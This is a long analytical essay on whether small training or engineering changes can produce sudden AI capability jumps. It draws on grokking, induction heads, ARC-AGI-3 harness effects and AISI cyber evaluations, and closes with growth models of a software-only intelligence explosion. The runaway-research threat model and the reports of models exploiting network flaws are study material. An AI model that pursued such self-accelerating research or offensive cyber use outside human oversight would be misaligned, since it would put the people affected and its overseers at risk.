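The researchers found similar splits in larger models. Training a language model from scratch 80 times costs too much, so they took the published Qwen2.5 models, scrambled some of the final layers and trained them again on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the versions with half a billion weights split into a group that scored close to zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent. All the versions with 1.5 billion weights scored roughly as well as the higher group. Since blind guessing earns 25 per cent on a test with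 four options, the successful models had mostly recovered the ability to give a valid answer. This is decent evidence that luck matters in real language models, but only for a basic ability.

Across 80 runs, the distribution of the models' general training error had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups. Engineers watch this number most closely, yet it could be the same for two runs whose models differed in what they could do.

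Baherwani and colleagues tracked how abilities changed in the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They examined five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, the copies are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1 per cent of the run.

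Baherwani and colleagues also found that the model had failed mainly because of some of its attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. They took the last copy saved before the model could do the task and made 16 of its heads draw on the same words as in the next copy. With no other change, the copy immediately gained most of the ability. So the earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed, like the program in the threshold argument that failed at one stage out of five.

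These experiments are better evidence for Vinge's view than the original graphs were. A new random seed is a smaller change than any tweak he could have had in mind, yet it may determine whether a model near the edge of what it can learn gains an ability. The experiments also show that a laboratory can reduce the surprise by training several models. If 20 per cent of runs at some size learn an ability, a laboratory that trains one model has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it, while one that trains ten has an 89 per cent chance.

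### Grokking

The longest delays occur in grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly becomes able to solve new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small networks learning arithmetic on a limited set of numbers.

In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest, where guessing would get about 1 per cent right.

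Within 1,000 training steps, the network was answering nearly all its training equations correctly. Its accuracy on new equations barely improved for 100,000 steps, then began to climb and was close to perfect by about a million. Anyone who had stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the settings. One of them is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In simplified form, the training rule becomes

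new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × slope

Power and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each weight lost 0.1 per cent of its value per step. A weight that received no other updates would shrink to 37 per cent of its size after 1,000 steps. This favours solutions that work with small weights, and a general rule can often work with weights too small to hold a long list of memorised answers. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as many examples as with most of the other changes the researchers tried. They left it out of the million-step run to show how late the improvement can come.

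The learning rate also had to be within a factor of about ten of the right value, or the networks didn't learn the general rule in the time allowed. On one task, when the networks were trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the typical time to learn the rule by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make that time five to eight times as long.

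*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026), a theory paper, suggests an even steeper dependence. It models a network that stays trapped in a poor solution until the randomness of training knocks it out. The logarithm of the expected wait is proportional to the batch size (how many examples the network processes per step) divided by the learning rate. If this relation holds exactly, doubling the batch size would lengthen a wait of 1,000 steps to a million. The model is deliberately minimal, and the proposed tests on the usual grokking tasks have not yet been done.

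So an ordinary adjustment can determine whether a network seems to fail or solves everything. But Power and colleagues found that the effect was much more pronounced on their artificial tasks than on natural data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They did this by controlling how large the weights were at the start, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models. A long delay therefore seems more like a result of particular settings than something every network has to go through.

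### What the network was doing while it waited

A network can make progress throughout training even if it scores near chance for most of that time and so seems catatonic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by examining the internal workings of one such network.

Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,800 of them. They worked out its final method by studying its weights. The network turns each number into an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by combining the rotations. It does this at five different rotation speeds and chooses the answer on which all five agree.

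Knowing this, the researchers could go back to earlier stages of training and look for the rotation method. They removed its five speeds from the network's output and checked how much worse the network did on the examples it had memorised. They also tried the reverse, keeping only those five speeds. Training turned out to have three phases, measured here in epochs, or complete passes through the training examples:

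| Epochs | What the ordinary scores show | What is happening inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Old examples mastered, new ones failed | The network memorises and doesn't use rotation |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | No change | The rotation method forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Sudden success on new examples | Weight decay clears away the memorised answers |

The network looked stuck for 8,000 epochs, more than half the time it took to succeed, while it was building the solution. The new method was already in place when the jump came, and the jump happened because the old method stopped interfering. Weight decay drives the last two phases, which explains why it affects the timing. With less weight decay, the jump came much later, and without it or some similar pressure, these networks never made the jump.

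This is the strongest experimental evidence against taking "catatonic" literally, but it has a serious limitation. The researchers could measure the progress of the rotation method only because they had seen the finished network and knew which five speeds to look for. They say they could not have predicted when the jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this limitation as typical of such measures, which researchers usually derive from a finished model and then apply to earlier stages of its training. Fermi, by contrast, could use his foil to make a forecast because he knew before he started that he needed to count neutrons.

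Yudkowsky's remark that somebody can always find a precursor afterwards also applies here. Progress was happening, but an engineer looking at a flat graph at epoch 9,000 would not have seen it.

### Induction heads

Researchers have seen one abrupt change in ordinary language models that they can recognise in advance. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Captain Okonkwo" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed "Captain" earlier and makes "Okonkwo" more likely. This helps a model use information from its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The heads form within a short window of training, and the model's in-context learning improves abruptly at the same time.

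An induction head depends on a simpler head that tracks which word came just before each word. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) checked when the two appeared in the public Pythia models. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training text, the simpler head was well developed, but the models were only about 2 per cent better at predicting a random sequence when it was repeated. At the next saved copy, after roughly 2.1 billion tokens, they typically gave the correct token some 16,000 times as much probability on the repeat. No copies were saved in between, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks. The order of events was the same in two other families of models.

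Howe then trained 30 small models, identical except for their random seeds, on a made-up language. They developed induction ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The appearance of the simpler head predicted when this would happen, typically 975 steps ahead, and the order in which the models developed that head almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction. The models' early behaviour contained no information about the timing. The general training error predicted it about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

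So the ability does appear abruptly, but someone who knows the mechanism can see an earlier sign of it. Howe showed that such a sign can easily mislead. In a language where the simpler head was useful for its own sake, it appeared in all ten models that could not develop induction. Howe avoided false alarms only by combining the sign with a test of behaviour. Rules about timing also may not carry over from one kind of jump to another. Halving the batch size more than doubled the gap between the early sign and the ability, whereas the noise theory of grokking would predict a shorter gap.

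Abilities can also disappear. The smallest Pythia model that Howe examined lost much of its induction ability later in training, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists earlier work in which in-context learning emerged and then faded. A laboratory that tests only the final copy of a model may miss abilities that an intermediate copy had.

### A reward that brought a model to life

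The experiments so far mostly concern models learning to predict text or complete equations. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a jump during reinforcement learning that matches Vinge's description better than any of the other jumps.

The researchers invented a family of programming puzzles in a new language, so that the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, failed every puzzle even with 128 attempts at each. They first used a common approach, rewarding the model only for programs that passed every test case, and it did not improve. The training method relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing when every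 attempt earns zero.

Next they gave partial credit for each test case passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still producing almost no complete solutions. Finally, they took a model trained with partial credit and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

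Such a plateau can end abruptly because successes let the model learn from more puzzles, which leads to more successes, until it runs out of puzzles to learn from. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle and could learn from a puzzle only if some attempts succeeded and others failed. If all the puzzles are equally hard and 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, the model can learn from fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles. That share rises to 15 per cent when 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and to 81 per cent when 10 per cent do.

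Here the model, the puzzles and the learning method stayed the same, and a change in the reward took the model from solving none of the puzzles to solving nearly all of them. The reward is a setting in exactly the sense Vinge's line requires. But the researchers designed the warm-up to get a model past this barrier, so only the timing could have surprised them.

The ability was also narrow. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle somewhat harder problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do, and 128 failures per puzzle don't prove that the original model would never have succeeded. But they show that success was very rare,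 and a developer who ran an ordinary test would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the puzzles.

### From toy tasks to frontier models

There is less evidence about larger models. The experiments with the most random seeds use tiny networks and artificial tasks. The largest model in which Baherwani and colleagues measured when abilities appeared has 410 million weights, and PaLM was already about 1,300 times that size in 2022. Zhao and colleagues describe training many seeds at large scale as prohibitively expensive. The evidence about each ability in the biggest models therefore usually comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how different another run would have been. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

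Among the small models, luck mattered less as size increased, because the larger ones learned the same task more reliably. Luck can still affect the largest models, because some tasks will always be at the edge of what models of the current size can learn. A new model is most likely to surprise its developers on those tasks.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results to Vinge's scenario is that every clear jump involved a narrow skill, such as copying a sequence, doing clock arithmetic or solving one family of puzzles, while starting an intelligence explosion would take much broader ability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking also occurs in the large-scale training of language models, at different times for different abilities. If many small jumps are scattered through training, broad competence could rise quite smoothly, as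 we would expect from Hanson's picture of many little insights.

Whether a model's overall ability appears suddenly depends on how its skills combine. Suppose a job draws on 100 skills, each of which arrives abruptly at a random moment during training. If the model's usefulness is the number of skills it has, progress will look steady, and the model will have about 50 skills, give or take 5, halfway through training. But if the job requires all 100, the chance that the model can do it is about 1 in 38,000 when training is 90 per cent complete, and rises to 37 per cent when training is 99 per cent complete.

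AI research probably resembles the first case while people work alongside the model, because they can supply whatever skills it lacks. A model with 95 of the 100 skills would already be valuable, and hard to mistake for an inert one. Research without people is closer to the second case, where gaining the last few skills could make a sudden difference. A laboratory that used its models heavily would at least know that they could do nearly the whole job, but one that tested them only on complete, unassisted projects might record repeated failures until they gained the last few skills.

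One experiment would largely settle whether abilities appear suddenly. A laboratory would take a model design large enough to do some AI research and train it about ten times, changing only the random seed and saving copies often. Before starting, it would choose a complete research task and list every partial measure it planned to use, including accuracy on each step, the probability given to correct answers, and performance after a little extra training on the task. It would need to choose these in advance because measures picked afterwards can make almost any jump look gradual. If, in several runs, the model went from never completing the task to usually completing it between one saved copy and the next, while all the partial measures stayed flat, then the earlier copies were inert. If the partial measures rose first, the earlier copies only seemed inert to people watching the final score.

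## How large the jumps from routine engineering have been

Few laboratories could afford to train a frontier model ten times to see how often an ability appears. But laboratories release new models every few weeks, and outsiders test each one. The results show how large the steps from ordinary development have been so far, though not how an ability developed within a training run.

### Steps in a broad index

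The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress across many kinds of task with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a single score built from nearly 40 tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI lists these models among the record holders:

| Released | New record holder | Score | Gain on the previous record |
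|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The two largest gains came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. (OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, and it scored slightly less, at 135.8.)

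Models without this kind of training had been improving by about 6 points a year, so each of the two gains equals roughly a year of earlier progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, which would make each gain equal to nine or ten months of progress. At the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since, each gain equals between five and six months, but this understates the gains because the reasoning models themselves produced the faster pace.

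On any of these estimates, the gains are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counts as a large discontinuity. At 6 points a year, a model would have had to jump from 130 to 190 to reach that threshold. The scores are also uncertain: Epoch's 90 per cent range for o1-mini is 133 to 138, so the first gain could have been as small as 3 points or as large as 8.

More than half of the lead over the old trend built up after the first reasoning models. If that trend had continued, the best model would have scored about 134 when o1 came out and about 144 when Claude Fable 5 came out eighteen months later. Instead, o1 was 8 points ahead of the trend and Fable 5 was nearly 19 points ahead, so anyone looking for a single startling experiment would have missed most of the effect.

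Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and identified reasoning models as the likely cause. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model went on sale.

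### Training on answers that a program can check

The main change behind reasoning models was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests. The model writes out its working and an answer, but the program checks only the answer.

In a simple version, the model attempts each problem 16 times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. No person grades the reasoning, so the model can drift towards any method that produces correct answers.

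The Chinese company DeepSeek tried an unusually pure form of this with R1-Zero, an experimental model released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a model trained to predict text, gave it no worked examples of reasoning, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. During training, the model began to write much longer reasoning and to recheck earlier steps, although nobody had programmed it to do either. The starting model had been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may already have had weak forms of these habits.

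Epoch's scores for two related models suggest how much such training can add. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model and released 25 days later, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about the same as the gain OpenAI made with its first reasoning models.

V3 was already a capable model, since it scored higher than the model that had held the record six months before. R1's success was not a complete surprise, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Training models to reason was a research programme with an uncertain result in 2024 but ordinary practice a year later, so whether it counts as a routine change depends on the date.

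### What a broad average leaves out

An index may barely change when one ability changes enormously. In a plain average of 40 test scores, a model that went from 0 to 100 per cent on one test would gain only 2.5 points. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any broad score has this weakness to some degree.

Equal steps on the index also need not be equal steps in ability, because the statistical model determines the spacing. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

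Models with nearly the same score on the index can still differ widely in a specific ability. Epoch gives two models from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 161.1 and 161.6 points respectively. But on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar situations, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as Sol.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games.

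Before the summer of 2026, leading models could hardly play them. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5 per cent around the start of June. Less than two months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent. These are the scores of five leading models under the same basic conditions:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
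| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Dividing each score by its distance from 100 per cent makes the rise look more regular. The results are about 0.004, 0.015, 0.085, 0.43 and 1.7, each roughly four to six times the one before. Someone who had noticed this pattern in mid-July could have guessed that the next leading model would score between 24 and 32 per cent. But this scale was chosen after the event, so the pattern is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result.

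Other early signs were barely visible in Opus 4.8's score of 1.5 per cent. ARC Prize observed that the model succeeded on some early levels and treated the games as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had treated them as pictures.

ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 test and was still partly wrong about how AI would do on it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it says it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the best software around it, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but said it was not AGI. It also noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

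### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and it reached 99.9 per cent with the other. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the surrounding software.

OpenAI had discovered the reason in July while investigating an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was "puzzled" that Sol did so badly at puzzle games when it could finish a Pokémon game and solve open problems in mathematics. It found two faults in the test's harness. After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only brief notes and a record of moves, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also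 began to delete the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other replaced old material with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. With the settings on, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

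The second harness that ARC Prize used for Astra makes the same two changes. The effect was greatest when the model had little chance to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with a memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Oddly, in the standard harness, Astra scored half as much with a little reasoning as with none. Someone who had tested it there only with a little reasoning would have badly underestimated the model.

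Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, so a gain like this is an elicitation gain. Astra could already infer the rules and plan its moves, but it kept losing its conclusions. Adding a memory let it use the abilities it had from training.

That explanation has limits, because the software around a model can also contribute abilities of its own. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it inside an elaborate agent system. The company credits the complete system, so the whole gain shouldn't be treated as ability hidden in the model. But what a laboratory might suddenly be able to do depends less on where the ability comes from than on how quickly somebody can add what is missing.

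The comparison also separates the effects of two changes that news reports combined. TNW notes that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Under the same conditions as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so about 55 points came from a new model and another 37 from the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the new model as the product of years of research and heavy investment. The harness used documented features that any developer could have switched on.

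### A skill that nobody set out to train

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jump in a more dangerous field, cybersecurity. It estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

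AISI also couldn't measure the break precisely, because its test had become too easy to show the models' limits. Only six of the tasks would take an expert 8 hours or more. Even though AISI limited how much text the models could process, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Even a big jump above such a fast trend may put a model only months ahead of it. A model that could handle tasks four times as long as the February trend predicted would be two doublings ahead, or about nine months. To be ten years ahead, it would have to handle tasks nearly 50 million times as long as predicted. The drawback of measuring jumps in years of past progress is that almost nothing can count as a large discontinuity once progress is fast. A nine-month lead can still do harm, because if a model can break into a network months earlier than expected, the network's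 owners may be unprepared.

AISI also tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are copies from different points in its development. The later one did better, completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts and an exercise that no model had finished before in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defences, but AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new model.

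Anthropic says nobody had aimed for these skills. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's security testers, who called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, saying Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, which the quotation doesn't establish. Ordinary training in programming would plausibly help, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvement across the industry.

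Anthropic seems to have expected Mythos Preview to be a strong model without knowing exactly what it would be strong at. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that it would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour safety review before staff could use an early version widely. Later tests showed what the company called a "striking leap" in cyber ability, including finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic then restricted the model to a small group of partners.

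AISI described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When two companies reach a similar level within weeks, steady progress across the field is a more likely cause than one laboratory's lucky choice of setting.

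### How close these cases come to Vinge's laboratory

The closest example in this record to a catatonic model is GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, an unfamiliar kind of task on which it scored 0.4 per cent. Within five months, another model scored 62.7 per cent. But GPT-5.5 was capable at other tasks. When OpenAI released it, only its Pro version ranked higher on Epoch's index, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 was good at breaking into computers.

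The harness change best fits "just tweaking some parameters". It used two existing settings, required no new training and little time, and nearly tripled a score. But the surprise was the reverse of the one Vinge described. OpenAI was surprised that its model did badly, because it already knew from other work that the model was capable. The jump in score after the fix was likely to surprise people who had relied on the public scores.

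Anthropic did not plan Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer systems. It was trying to improve the model generally, and the ability turned out strong enough that Anthropic changed its release plans. This supports the argument that developers can build a more capable system than they intended. It gives less support to the idea that a small change could cause such a jump, because Anthropic trained a whole new model that it expected to be powerful.

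None of these gains combined an inert starting point, a small change and a broad new ability. The broadest gains on the index came from a new way of training, and each equalled about a year's progress. The most dramatic gains were confined to a single kind of task. None of the gains produced a system that could take over AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been about any earlier model.

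The two kinds of jump could still occur together. Suppose a model learns most of what it needs for AI research as a by-product of training in coding, as Mythos Preview seems to have learned to attack networks, but the laboratory tests it with a harness that discards its reasoning. The model might score close to zero until an engineer corrected the harness, perhaps for an unrelated reason. Each kind of jump has happened separately. The combination is less likely if the laboratory's own researchers use the model every day with good software, as OpenAI's did, because they would already know that the low score was wrong.

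Retesting old models with newer harnesses would help separate new abilities from better elicitation. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and the same weights could be run again with the memory that Astra had. If GPT-5.5 then scored 50 per cent, a change of software alone could have produced most of the summer's rise. If it still scored close to zero, the later models must have gained something in training. Laboratories could do the same for AI research by keeping a fixed set of complete projects and running each old model on them whenever they improve the harness.

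Finding out who would be surprised also requires written predictions. Before each training run or harness change, a laboratory could record the score it expected on every project, with a range, and give a sealed copy to an outside body. Vinge's picture would gain real support if a model failed at every stage of the projects with the best available harness, an ordinary change then let it complete most of them, and the result fell far outside the range its developers had predicted.

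## Whether one jump could set off a runaway

If an ordinary change unexpectedly turned a model that failed at every AI research project on Monday into one that completed most of them on Friday, that wouldn't yet be an intelligence explosion. The model would first have to help build a successor, which would have to contribute even more to the model after it, and so on for many rounds, just as k has to stay above 1 for a runaway in the nuclear pile.

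I. J. Good thought a runaway would unquestionably follow. Economists who have since modelled it think it depends on a few quantities. They disagree about most of these, partly because only the AI companies could measure them properly.

### One turn of the loop

AI research is a loop. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, writes the code and runs experiments to test it. The laboratory combines the successful ideas and trains a new model, which helps with the next round. A runaway in this loop without any additional chips would be a software-only explosion. That kind is the most relevant to Vinge's scenario, because a laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

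*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes four things that could slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find. Experiments need chips, and training needs data. Some tasks are hard to automate. Some steps take a long time however clever the researchers are, especially training a frontier model, which can take three months or more. The paper's 22 authors include senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

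A little arithmetic shows how much the tasks that resist automation matter. Suppose AI does some share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed:

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 98 to 99 per cent automation adds as much speed as all the automation before it, so a routine improvement that removed one of the last obstacles could have a surprisingly large effect. Real tasks don't combine this neatly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) treats AI's effect on a field as dependent on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

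*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of AI improvement. A more efficient AI lets a laboratory run more copies on the same chips, while a more capable one reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, extra copies help less and less as long as people still have to do some of the work.

Waiting for training to finish also limits the speed. Suppose one round takes 90 days, 60 of them for training. If AI made the other 30 days of work a hundred times faster, the round would still take just over 60 days.

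### The growth model

Most analyses of the loop use a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, which counts people and AI systems by how much research they do. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

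growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The pace of progress is multiplied by 2^λ when research labour doubles and divided by 2^β when software quality doubles, because the researchers have used up the easier ideas. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, the percentage growth rate of software quality keeps falling.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = mA, where m is a constant. Substituting this gives

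growth rate = m^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty. Progress slows when r is below 1.

Here is how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took 4.5 months, which is the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use:

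| Doubling | λ − β = 0.39 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| 9th | 16 days | 4.5 months | 39 months |

The left-hand column uses the averages of some historical estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Both columns begin at the same speed, but nine doublings would take 17 months in the left-hand column and more than twelve years in the right-hand one.

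Taken literally, the left-hand column reaches infinity after about 19 months, which nobody in the debate expects. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because progress will run into physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### How good the estimates are

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They counted years of total progress at recent rates, which came from both better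 software and more computing power, so better software alone would have to match the gains from both.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from three subfields of AI. The estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, with 90 per cent ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never duplicated each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents the standard model with λ no greater than 1 for this reason. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That wouldn't change the conclusion much, but the high λ suggests that the data don't measure the quantities in the model. For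 instance, research labour is measured as the number of people who published papers in each subfield, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains credited to software may have needed the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out later training and the software around the model, which could make them too low.

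The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it seems. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the 22-author paper, and Davidson and Houlden note in their summary that their own work draws heavily on the same earlier estimates as Eth and Davidson's.

### A sudden crowd of researchers

The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research. But a jump in ability could produce a large initial burst of progress whatever the value of r.

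Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, but it shows how large a hardware overhang might already be.

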